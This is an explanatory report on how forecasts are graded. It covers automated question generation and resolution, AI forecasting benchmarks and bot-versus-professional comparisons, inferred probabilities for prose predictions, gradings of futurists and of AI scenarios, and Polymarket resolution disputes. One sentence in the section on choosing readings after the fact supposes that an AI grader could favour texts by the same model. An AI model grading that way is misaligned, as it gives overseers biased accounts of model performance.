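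Karger and colleagues want a portfolio in which some questions are rigorous and others relevant. For questions that can't resolve soon, they suggest reciprocal scoring. The organizers split skilled forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Feedback arrives within days, even for an event decades away. But the feedback measures agreement between forecasters, who may all be wrong in the same way, so Karger and colleagues propose trusting the method only where it also helps to predict objective outcomes. The method could show an evaluator how skilled forecasters read an assistant's vague prediction, but not whether the prediction came true.

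Relevance should matter more in grading an assistant's statements than in a tournament. A tournament organizer who finds "war" too hard to define can ask about something else and lose only that topic. But an assistant has already made its statement to a user, so an evaluator who substitutes an easier question is no longer testing that statement. Skipping the statement creates the selection problem described earlier, in which an assistant's vague claims drop out of its record.

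### From 2,500 texts to 1,499 questions

Writing questions by hand is slow, and telling good forecasters from great ones takes more than 1,000 hard questions, according to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*. The company's solution is the automated system of Bosse and colleagues, which turns ordinary text into resolvable questions with very little human help. It is therefore the closest existing model for software that would make an assistant's predictions checkable.

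The system starts with "seeds", texts that supply a subject. For the published test, the researchers used about 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. Without a seed, language models tended to propose topics that were too broad or too far from current events.

An AI agent then reads each seed, searches the web and proposes up to seven rough questions, which have a clear general point but are worded too loosely to resolve. Without web search, models invented sources and wrote questions about outdated plans, such as whether a space mission would fly in 2025 when its operator had already postponed it to 2026. The 2,500 seeds produced 14,073 rough questions.

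Another agent refines each rough question. It defines the terms, finds a source that will exist on the resolution date, sets a start and an end date with a time zone, and describes the current state of affairs. Four more agents, the verifiers, then examine the result:

- One judges whether it is a good forecasting question, meaning that more research should lead to a better forecast.
- One judges whether informed people would agree on the outcome.
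- One judges whether an AI agent could find the outcome, after checking that the source exists and is free to read.
- One makes a quick forecast, to catch questions with an obvious answer.

A question had to get the top rating from the first three verifiers. The researchers had planned to discard questions with a quick forecast below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few. After software removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about 11% of the rough ones.

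The instructions for refinement include an example of a vague question becoming precise. The agent should look for one measurable part that can stand for the whole. For "Will China and Taiwan go to war before 2027", that could be either side firing more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, because "missile" is much easier to define than "war". The deadline in the example also moves from 2027 to 2025, apparently by accident, which would change the probability too. Following the rest of the instructions, a finished question might read:

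> Between January 1 and December 31, 2027 (UTC), will the armed forces of China or Taiwan fire more than 10 missiles within 24 hours at territory or ships that the other controls? Ballistic, cruise and anti-ship missiles count, whether or not they hit anything, but test launches into open sea do not. The question resolves as true if at least two of Reuters, AFP and the Associated Press report such an attack by January 7, 2028, and as false otherwise.

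A clairvoyant or a careful reader of the news could answer this question. But it would resolve as false for a year-long naval blockade without missiles, which many people would call a war, and as true for a single exchange of fire that ended the next morning. A forecaster might reasonably give different probabilities to this question and to whether there will be a war, such as 5% for one and 8% for the other.

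Bosse and colleagues tell the refining agent that faithfulness to the original question is desirable but that quality comes first. A system for grading assistants would need to put faithfulness first, keeping even a dull question, or one whose answer is nearly certain, if it matches what the assistant's sentence meant.

### Checking the questions and the outcomes

The researchers asked outside expert forecasters to rate 149 of the questions, all of which had passed every automated check. The paper reports that the forecasters accepted 122 (75.2%), called 25 (16.8%) trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. These numbers add up to 159, so 122 must be a misprint for 112, which fits both the total and the percentage.

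Fewer questions than that failed in practice. The questions covered events between mid-October and the end of December 2025, and in January 2026 three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro looked up each outcome. If they disagreed, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 joined them. An expert also resolved a random 100 questions by hand and found that three had to be annulled. The government shutdown caused one of these cases. The other two were faults in the questions, because the allowed sources did not publish the required data.

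The paper estimates an annulment rate of 3.9% (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%). This is higher than the sample's rate of 3 in 100 because the researchers first treated every possible rate as equally likely, which is equivalent to adding one annulled question and one valid question to the sample (4/102). They compare the estimate with a historical rate of roughly 8% at Metaculus and conclude that their questions are at least as good as those written by humans.

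That conclusion needs some caution because the interval just includes 8% and the Metaculus figure comes without a sample size or dates. The comparison also favours the automated pipeline, because its questions ran for less than three months, while many Metaculus questions run for years, which gives their sources more time to disappear. The annulment rate would probably be higher for a prediction about "the next few years".

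The automated resolver made four errors in the 100 checked cases, which gives an estimated error rate of 4.9% (interval 1.6% to 9.8%). It got two outcomes wrong, one in each direction, and gave outcomes to two questions that it should have annulled. In the whole set it annulled only five questions (0.3%), whereas the expert's rate of 3% implies about 45, so roughly 40 questions in the benchmark have an outcome they shouldn't have. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none, because all five annulments came from the Claude agent, which was given only the 131 disputed questions.

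Outcomes were hardest to establish when nothing had happened. A US attack on Greenland would be widely reported, but an agent has to check a database to find out whether the US Treasury added five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents got that question wrong because they treated a lack of search results as evidence. On a question about road-safety grants, they accepted the page as it stood because its "last updated" date fell within the right period. The Claude agent either recognized that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the right dates.

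Repeating the check with a similar agent helped only somewhat. The two Gemini copies with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the differently instructed copy on about 100, which suggests that agents with the same instructions make some of the same mistakes.

The resolver also had instructions to be extremely literal and to put the criteria above any reasonable interpretation of the question. This makes outcomes reproducible, but any mismatch between the criteria and the original meaning directly affects the score, as it did with the North Korean missile.

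### Why the models expected too many events

The answer was yes for 29% of the 1,494 questions with an outcome. The five combinations of models that Bosse and colleagues tested gave average forecasts between 37% and 42%, which were about 8 to 13 percentage points too high.

The models still had skill. Their Brier scores were between 0.134 and 0.179, while forecasting 29% every time would have scored 0.207. But lowering every forecast by the average gap would have improved the models' scores by the square of the gap, which is between 0.006 and 0.016 (ignoring forecasts that would fall below zero). A model could therefore gain an amount comparable to the 0.015 difference between the two best combinations just by learning that most tournament questions resolve as false. The average gap also explains at least a fifth of each model's calibration error, and possibly much more.

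The models were overconfident about change but underconfident about the status quo. On average, they gave the status quo about a 60% chance of holding, and it held 71% of the time.

The error comes from the models, because they had enough information to give lower probabilities. They had the exact criteria and deadlines, along with instructions to put extra weight on the status quo. However, the size of the error depends heavily on which questions the system selected.

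One reason is the questions about institutions' announced plans, which almost always resolved as false. As an invented example, suppose that models gave these events an average probability of 45%, that 2% of them happened, and that the models were right on average about everything else. These questions would then produce the whole gap if they made up between 18 and 30% of the set. The paper doesn't give their number, but regulatory and policy actions alone made up 22.5% of the set, so a share of that size is conceivable. With a one-year deadline, many of the same plans would have gone through, and the models would have looked better calibrated even with the same information about institutions.

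Another reason is the rule of aiming for uncertain outcomes. In the invented hiring example, the fall in junior hiring has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 10 points. If the question writer and the forecaster are both language models that think the mean is 13%, the writer picks 13% as the most uncertain threshold. The forecaster then gives a 50% chance to a larger fall, which happens 38% of the time, so the forecast is 12 points too high. With a threshold of 30%, the same mistaken belief would give a forecast of 4% for an event that happens 2% of the time. The rule therefore puts questions where a mistaken belief shared by writer and forecaster harms calibration most. The yes rate of 29% suggests that something like this happened, because the refining agent was supposed to aim for probabilities between 30 and 70%.

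Wrongly recorded outcomes probably explain little of the gap between the models' average forecasts and the recorded frequency of events. If the resolver's error rate is 4.9% and every error was a true event recorded as false, the real frequency would be 34%, still below every model's average. If the error rate is at the top of its interval, the real frequency would be 39%, which would close most of the gap. But both figures assume that all the errors go in the same direction, and the expert found one in each.

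Human-written questions also have a low yes rate, with about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolving as true. People tend to write questions about things that might change. An assistant's prose may instead contain many safe statements that a trend will continue. Correcting a model for the tournament's yes rate could therefore make its ordinary statements less accurate.

Human forecasts on the same questions would help distinguish the two explanations. If professionals also averaged 40%, the questions would be unusually misleading, and if they averaged 30%, the models would be mainly responsible for the error. Bosse and colleagues hired experts to rate questions and check outcomes, but not to forecast. Their questions all cover the same eleven weeks, and 121 of them concern diplomacy over the war in Gaza, where one agreement could have settled several at once.

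The measured calibration was also less stable than the rankings of the models suggest. On a random 500 of the questions, the calibration part of Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score was 0.026, twice its value on the full set and as high as that of the worst combination on the full set. The researchers then gave Gemini forecasts for three to five narrower subquestions before it answered each of the 500 main questions. The calibration part fell to 0.008, while discrimination worsened from 0.091 to 0.083. The total score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, so the whole gain came from better calibration. Tournament organizers also break broad topics into narrower questions, and here doing so seems to have helped the forecaster as well.

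### AI forecasters against professionals

Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports the latest comparison. The table shows the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well.

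| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The change since mid-2025 is large. In the summer comparison, the difference between the teams was tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could actually be ahead by as much as 6 points, which is still much less than the 20-point gap a year earlier.

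Individual professionals kept a small advantage in the summer, when four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Choosing which bots to include in a team also matters, since a team of all 274 scored 12 points below the professionals. In the spring, Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots won by larger margins. None of these scores measures calibration separately from discrimination.

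Results from other contests are similar. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) noted that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup in August, with a bot in the lead. He works with a company that builds such agents, but the standings are public. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized systems.

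ForecastBench is harder to interpret. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts were a snapshot from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but teamwork and updating are normal parts of superforecasting.

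Good Judgment's other objection matters more for calibration. For some questions, ForecastBench shows models the current prediction-market price, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that 442 scored worse than the price they had seen, while none demonstrably beat it. A model that repeats market prices is as well calibrated as the market, so its score is little evidence of what it means by "probably" when it has no market to consult.

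Good average calibration can also hide errors in particular fields. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched the observed frequencies across the 12 domains but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. AI itself may be one of the difficult subjects. Alexander writes that top forecasters, human and machine, have underestimated its progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. A single surprise at 5% proves little, but repeated errors in one direction are evidence of poor calibration. A score averaged over elections, sport and interest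 rates may therefore be a poor guide to how far to trust an assistant's predictions about AI and jobs.

Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. An example of a conditional question is how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. Causal questions, such as whether the win would cause the crash, are harder still, because a recession could cause both. Tournaments rarely ask causal questions, since nobody can observe, for example, what hiring would have been without AI coding tools.

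The tournament bots also had far more help than an assistant gets in conversation. In the spring contest, the prompt for Metaculus's own bots included the question, its background, the resolution criteria, the fine print, a summary of recent news and the date. Someone else had already chosen the event, threshold, deadline and source. An assistant advising a student about a computer science degree makes those choices itself, usually without stating them, so a model that forecasts well on fully specified questions may still use "significantly" and "soon" in misleading ways. The Metaculus prompt asks each bot to describe in prose how the event might or might not happen before giving a probability, but Metaculus scores only the probability.

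## Grading predictions written in ordinary prose

An assistant's answer to a student is more like a newspaper column or an intelligence report than a tournament question, because its predictions also lack a fixed threshold or a stated probability. Several researchers have graded predictions in texts like these. They had to make the same choices as a tournament organizer, but they usually already knew what had happened.

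### Asking readers what probability a text implies

The inferred-probability method of Lehner and colleagues scores published forecasts as they stand, in four steps:

1. Extract every unconditional prediction from a document, keeping the original wording even where it is vague.
2. Give the list and the document to several readers. Each writes down the probability that the text implies for each event, whatever they believe themselves. Average their answers.
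3. Give the events alone, in the past tense, to other people who haven't seen the document. These raters research each event independently and answer on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "I don't know" in the middle.
4. Compare the probabilities with the outcomes, using the same measures as for any numerical forecast.

The third step makes it hard for a rater to pick the reading that suits the forecast. A rater could still guess which way the document leaned, because authors mostly write about what they expect to happen.

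In one of the documents, a 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, US intelligence agencies jointly judged that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence". Two readers took this to mean an 80% and an 85% chance that outside actors would not be a major driver, and a third declined to answer. Of the two raters who judged the outcome, one thought outside actors had been a major driver and the other didn't know. The researchers accepted the single answer and counted the forecast as wrong. When two raters contradicted each other, as they did on whether Turkey had eliminated a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, the researchers dropped the event.

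The researchers applied the method to 237 predicted events in 14 documents about politics: nine from Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's and two National Intelligence Estimates. Three people read all the documents. On the 201 events where all three gave a probability, their intraclass correlation was 0.70, which is fairly good agreement (1 would mean identical answers). But some readers gave consistently higher probabilities than others. One averaged 71% and another 62%, so the choice of reader alone could change measured overconfidence by 9 points.

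Raters also had difficulty agreeing on what had happened. When two raters both judged an event true or false, they agreed 79% of the time. If their errors were independent, each was wrong about 12% of the time, more than twice the error rate of the automated resolver in Bosse and colleagues' study. Fifty of the 237 events (21%) ended up without an outcome, compared with an estimated annulment rate of about 4% for the purpose-written questions in that study.

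The other 187 forecasts were surprisingly well calibrated. Across the probability levels, the inferred probability differed from the observed frequency by an average of 11 percentage points. Of the 51 events at the 90% level, 41 (80%) happened, and correcting for rater errors raised this to 84%. Studies in which political experts stated their own probabilities found similar calibration. The paper's figures for calibration and discrimination imply a Brier score of about 0.19, compared with 0.24 for always forecasting the overall frequency of 61%.

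Lehner and colleagues put little weight on the average gap between probability and outcome, which was 0.36 and looks poor. People who write such reports leave out obvious forecasts and prefer to describe what is likely, so 61% of the forecasts fell between 70% and 90%. A perfectly calibrated writer who published only forecasts at 75% would have an average gap of 0.375. Calibration is less affected by this selection, so it is the better measure for prose.

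Eleven of the documents were several years old when the readers saw them, so knowing the outcome could have influenced what the readers thought the text implied. To test this, the researchers compared older Stratfor forecasts with three from 2011 that the readers had judged near the start of the forecast period. Calibration was about the same in both groups. The average probability was higher for events that happened than for those that didn't, by 37 points in the 2011 documents and 15 points in the older ones. Hindsight would have made the gap larger in the older documents.

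However, that advantage comes entirely from one document. Readers gave an average probability of 7.5% to the 14 events in the 2011 Sudan forecast that didn't happen. In the other two documents from 2011, events that happened had slightly *lower* inferred probabilities than events that didn't. (The paper's row for Iran and Iraq in 2011 doesn't match its totals and probably contains a misprint, but this result holds with either the printed figures or figures calculated from the totals.) This would fit with hindsight having helped readers of the older documents, but it could also be chance, since the other two 2011 documents contain only 36 events.

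A follow-up study made most of the events precise. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 questions from 41 intelligence reports and put them to a prediction market inside the US intelligence community. In their fictional example, the forecast in a report is that a country "will be more at risk of widespread internal violence in the next year". The question is whether two groups will have a confrontation that kills at least 100 people within a week. Experienced analysts then inferred the probability the report implied for that question.

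On average, the market's probabilities were 11 points closer to the outcome than the inferred ones. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputes the conclusion that the market was more accurate than the reports. One difficulty is that the report in the example doesn't mention 100 deaths, so any probability a reader gives for that event is partly the reader's own forecast, and an error in it may not come from the report.

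The study also kept 28 "fuzzy" questions in the reports' own wording, such as whether "elements of" one group would "seek to confront" another. The market's administrators had discretion over these and resolved all 28. In the earlier study, raters worked independently and could say they didn't know, and they left a fifth of the events unresolved. The share of vague claims that get an outcome therefore seems to depend heavily on who decides and whether they can decline.

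### Three science-fiction writers

In 2022, the consultancy Arb Research graded predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, explains that he commissioned the work to find out how well thoughtful people predict the distant future when they aren't famous for being right about it. Arb searched about a third of the writers' nonfiction and scored each prediction for correctness:

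- 0: unambiguously wrong
- 1: ambiguous or a near miss
- 2: unambiguously right

A second scale measured difficulty from 1 to 5. A prediction scored 1 if it was already generally known, 2 if experts agreed on it, 3 if it was speculative but followed a trend, 4 if it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and 5 if there was no trend to base it on.

Karnofsky's headline rates leave out the middle category. The table gives his counts for predictions at least 30 years ahead and adds the rates that result from counting that category as wrong or as right.

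| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Rate without the ambiguous | Ambiguous as wrong | Ambiguous as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Asimov's rate varies by 21 points depending on how the ambiguous cases are counted, and he overtakes Clarke in the last column. Heinlein comes last in every column. On predictions with a difficulty of 4 or 5, Heinlein was right once and wrong 16 times, while Asimov was right 10 times and wrong 11 times.

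Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. This could produce the wrong deadline. One reader asked Karnofsky why Asimov had predicted in 1990 that people would build permanent cities in space within ten years. Arb's data collector found that most of the book was about the year 2000, but that this passage gave no date more precise than the year 3000. The prediction was moved from the graded set to the unresolved set.

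Readers also disputed what some sentences meant. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "much sooner" than in fifty years. Arb marked this wrong, and a reader objected that Sputnik flew eight years later. The data collector replied that Heinlein was discussing old people retiring to the Moon, so he meant mass travel. The reader checked his own copy and agreed that the context supported that reading. Arb had given full marks to another prediction, that a continent-wide "electronic brain" would control all aircraft. After the same reader objected, the score was lowered to "ambiguous", though the reader thought the prediction was plainly wrong. Arb paid for corrections like these and recorded them publicly.

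The software engineer Dan Luu found Arb's grading too generous. He argues that near misses should count as misses and that only truly ambiguous cases should be excluded. He also objects that Arb gave full marks to a statement that computers "may well" be used to foster human creativity, which nothing could have proved false. He adds that hit rates on vague predictions are weak evidence of how often precise ones come true. Arb itself had noted that almost none of the predictions specified a year, a technology and a measure.

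Luu's own results show how much a score can depend on the grader's strictness. An article that credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy cited a Wikipedia list of his predictions. Luu graded that list and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7%.

When several people grade the same predictions, the result also depends on how their ratings are combined. In an earlier exercise, 34 volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Pooling all the ratings gives a figure of 12% "true". Luu calls that number meaningless because the volunteers could skip questions as they liked, and finds only three predictions whose average rating rounds to "true". *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the figures and agreed on the three, but found six predictions with a median of 1 and 14 where 1 was the most common rating. The share rated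 "true" therefore ranges from 3% to 13%, depending on the method. For the prediction about cochlear implants, 1 was the most common rating but many people gave 4 or 5, probably because they interpreted "very effective" and "widely used" differently.

The reply also defends partial credit, arguing that a 1960 prediction of an unlikely event for 2010 that happened in 2011 is wrong in a very different way from a prediction for 1965 that still hasn't come true. This is a good reason to score near misses separately, but not to leave them out of the total. A commenter added that Luu criticizes futurists for being too certain while refusing to grade their uncertain statements. On reflection, the commenter decided that the two points were mostly unrelated, since "may" gives a grader less to work with than a confident claim or a probability. But refusing to grade an AI assistant's "may" statements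 would exclude much of what needs testing, and the inferred-probability method at least assigns such words a number.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, wrote a story about how AI might develop in each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the story's predictions for 2022 to 2024 on Arb's scales.

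| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The post's total row lists the last two columns as 8 and 6, which is an addition error.) Kokotajlo was right on 54% of all the predictions, or 73% excluding the ambiguous ones. That is impressive for a text written a year before ChatGPT, and some of the correct predictions were specific, such as the computing power used in the largest training run of 2024.

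The grader spent about an hour scoring the predictions, mostly relied on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to another forecaster. Some claims had no grading criteria, such as "The hype is building", which became "In 2022, the hype is building".

The post also multiplies correctness by difficulty to get a "smartness" score, on which Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 and Asimov 2.50. The grader warns that the comparison is unfair because Asimov was looking about 36 years ahead. The formula is also flawed because it rewards vague predictions that are bold. An ambiguous prediction with a difficulty of 5 scores 5, while one that matched expert consensus and clearly came true scores only 4.

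The grader then tried to automate the work with o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. The model extracted 29 predictions, and the grader judged 23 of them valid. The grader reported finding 33 by hand. Two of the model's 23 were predictions the grader had missed, including one in an aside that contained the word "predict".

The model made errors that would have changed the score. It merged a sentence about the size, cost and training time of the largest models into one prediction. If three such claims are independent and each has an 80% chance of being true, all three come true only 51% of the time, so merging them makes a forecaster look much less accurate. The model also turned a passage about 2024 into a claim about China's plans "by 2030", and later graded that claim as if 2030 had already arrived.

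The post gives three examples of passages the model missed altogether, and all three predict that something will fail or not happen. One says that AIs won't cleverly deceive humans, and the other two say that certain techniques won't work reliably. Three examples can't establish a pattern, but an extractor that tended to skip such statements would leave mostly predictions of change, and models have tended to be overconfident about those in forecasting tests.

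The grader tested o3-mini's ability to judge whether predictions came true using only the 2022 and 2023 predictions, because the model's training data ended in October 2023 and it had no web search. On a scale from 0 to 2, its correctness scores differed from the grader's by an average of 0.75 points. The two therefore disagreed on 75% of the predictions if every disagreement was by one point, or about 38% if every disagreement was by two. The grader's own scores are an imperfect standard because the grader made them quickly.

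A smaller test gave better results. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer had AI models extract and grade predictions from one newspaper article by Asimov. In a run he considered representative, the model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb. But he had adjusted the prompt to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement partly reflects how well the prompt fits those graders. The number of predictions also changed from run to run, so two evaluators using the same model could end up grading different claims. With settings meant to make its output repeatable, GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions in the same article, and the reasoning model o1 found between 12 and 17.

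### Grading forecasts about AI

"AI 2027", published in April 2025, contained more numbers than the earlier story, and its authors graded the 2025 part themselves. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions instead of over categories gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. The authors prefer the 65% figure because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which they consider less central. That reason is sensible, but readers would have less cause to worry about the weighting if it had been published with the scenario.

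Even a numerical prediction can be graded against two baselines. The authors compared the length of coding tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time with what they had predicted. Progress was 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from their model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their published graph, which contained an error. The grade therefore depends on whether the prediction is taken to be what the model implied or what readers saw.

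The authors graded the qualitative predictions in prose, with verdicts such as "broadly accurate". The scenario said that coding agents would take instructions through the workplace chat programs Slack or Teams. The authors doubted that much of this had happened, but judged "the spirit of the prediction" correct because people were using agents more autonomously. The scenario also said that companies would update their models "frequently". One reader took this to mean daily or weekly retraining and gave the prediction a B or B−. One author replied that the scenario places continual learning in early 2027, so the reader was wrong to apply it to 2025. The context supports the author, but a reader couldn't have known this from the sentence alone.

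The *AI 2027 tracker* (2026) uses AI agents to gather evidence every week on 53 predictions from the AI 2027 scenario, and a person approves each change of status. It listed 27 (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. Another 13 were "emerging", 9 were "not yet testable" and 4 were "behind". The tracker has no status for "wrong", so a failed prediction can only be listed as "behind".

People are also delegating more of the judgment to AI. *How did Leo do* (2026) uses Claude to check the main claims of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", and credits Claude with the substantive analysis. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the author scored ten of their own predictions with a lot of help from two AI models. One prediction was that AI would not yet play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old. The author considered it falsified after the model Fable finished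 a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, which seemed close to a child's time. Speed is a reasonable measure of playing "as well as" a child, but so is the number of moves or mistakes, and the author settled on speed after seeing the result. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) states what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts, which limits later changes but can't undo the initial choice of how to read a prediction.

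### Choosing a reading after the fact

Choosing how to read a prediction after the outcome is known can distort grading more than a badly chosen threshold. Suppose each prediction in a set has two fair readings, and the two give different results in a fifth of cases. If either reading is fixed in advance, 50% of the predictions come true. A sympathetic grader who knows the outcomes and always picks the favourable reading will find 60% true, and a hostile one who always picks the unfavourable reading will find 40% true. Even an honest grader can do this. If a fall in junior hiring shows up only in job advertisements, for example, advertisements may seem the natural thing to count. An AI grader could also favour some texts, especially one by the same model or one that it has seen praised.

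The gradings by Arb and of Kokotajlo's story are also limited as models for testing calibration because nobody recorded how confident the forecasters were. Kokotajlo said in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that the story was his best guess, not a claim to be confident in every detail. His record of 19 right out of 35 fits good calibration if his predictions are read as 54% likely on average, but shows serious overconfidence if they are all read as near-certain.

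This problem has led to disagreement over *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Judges rated about 45% of its forecasts as accurate. A researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy read the book as claiming 90 to 95% confidence and concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident. Karnofsky accepts that past forecasters were often overconfident, but considers 40 to 50% a respectable accuracy rate for interesting predictions. The two conclusions are compatible because the first is about calibration and the second is about how much the forecasters knew.

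An evaluator of AI assistants could also write several precise versions of each sentence in advance and ask readers to infer a probability for each. Lehner and colleagues suggest this option for comparing different sources. For the hiring prediction, readers might give 75% to a fall of more than 5% and 35% to a fall of more than 20%. Their probabilities would then reflect the vagueness of "significantly", and the raters would only have to look up the actual figure. As with the 100 deaths in the intelligence example, some readers would rely on their own forecasts where the sentence is vague. Stastny and Lehner asked readers for their personal probabilities before they read each report. An evaluator who did the same could check how closely the inferred probabilities follow the readers' own beliefs.

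## Disputes over how prediction markets resolve

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of roughly 70%. Traders can lose a lot of money over how somebody reads a rule, whereas the graders of futurists' books lost nothing by reading a sentence generously. Traders therefore look for gaps in the wording that an unpaid grader might never notice. The resulting disputes are public on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets.

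### From proposal to vote

Every Polymarket contract has a title and a set of rules, which name a source, an end date and the treatment of edge cases. The title only describes the question, and the rules decide it. For most contracts, Polymarket leaves the decision to UMA, a blockchain-based system in which holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on disputed outcomes. The process has four steps:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750, which they lose if the proposal is wrong or premature.
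2. For two hours, anyone can challenge the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the proposal becomes final.
3. A challenge starts a second round, with a new proposal and another chance to object.
4. If someone challenges the second proposal too, people submit evidence in a chat channel for one or two days. Token holders then vote for about two days, and each vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it.

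A contract that goes through every step takes four to six days to resolve. According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone can propose an outcome, but Nechepurenko (2026) notes in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* that a newer version of UMA's software can restrict proposals to approved accounts.

Voters can choose yes, no, an even split of the money, or "too early", which means that the contract must wait for another proposal. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, classified 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. Of these, 54% ended in "too early", 25% in yes, 19% in no and 2% in "unknown". In the "too early" cases, somebody had proposed an outcome before the rules allowed one, and the contract's wording may have been clear.

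Polymarket can also clarify the rules after trading has begun, as long as it keeps the question's basic intent. Nechepurenko's blockchain records contain 1,604 disputes and 1,549 clarifications. A clarified contract may resolve without a dispute, but anyone who forecast before the clarification was answering a slightly different question. A calibration study that uses only the final rules will miss the difference.

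### A suit, a peace deal and a bitcoin sale

In 2025, traders disagreed about whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit. A contract with more than $200 million in trading would pay out if he appeared in public in one between May 22 and June 30. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it lacked traditional elements such as a tie. Traders proposed and challenged both outcomes, and the final decision was "No". The co-founder of UMA, the system used to settle the dispute, rejected accusations of manipulation.

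The traders disagreed about what "suit" meant, so more evidence about Zelenskyy's clothes wouldn't have settled the dispute. An undefined word also makes the price hard to interpret. Suppose that before the summit there was an 80% chance that he would wear an outfit like this, and a 40% chance that voters would then call it a suit. The fair price would be 32 cents if no other outfit could count as a suit. Someone who read that price as the chance that he would dress formally would get a number that is much too low.

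The next dispute, in June 2026, was over whether an agreement between the United States and Iran was final enough to count as a "permanent peace deal". Traders had bet on whether the two countries would reach one, with separate contracts for different deadlines. According to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026), an agreement qualified if it stated that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise signalled a "lasting end" to them. Just before the June 15 deadline, the two governments announced a memorandum of understanding. CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?* explains that the text declared an "immediate and permanent end to military operations" but also committed both sides to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. On June 17, President Trump said that the US would go back to shooting if he didn't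 like the deal. The token holders still decided the contract should resolve as "Yes".

The rules defined "permanent" partly with the word "lasting", which is just as open to interpretation. An evaluator who defined a "significant" fall in hiring as a "substantial" one would have the same problem. Nobody could observe on June 15 whether the peace would last, so the contract had to depend on what the governments had declared. CTech's article mentions attacks by both sides in the week before it appeared. A forecaster who correctly doubted that the peace would last could therefore still be wrong under the contract.

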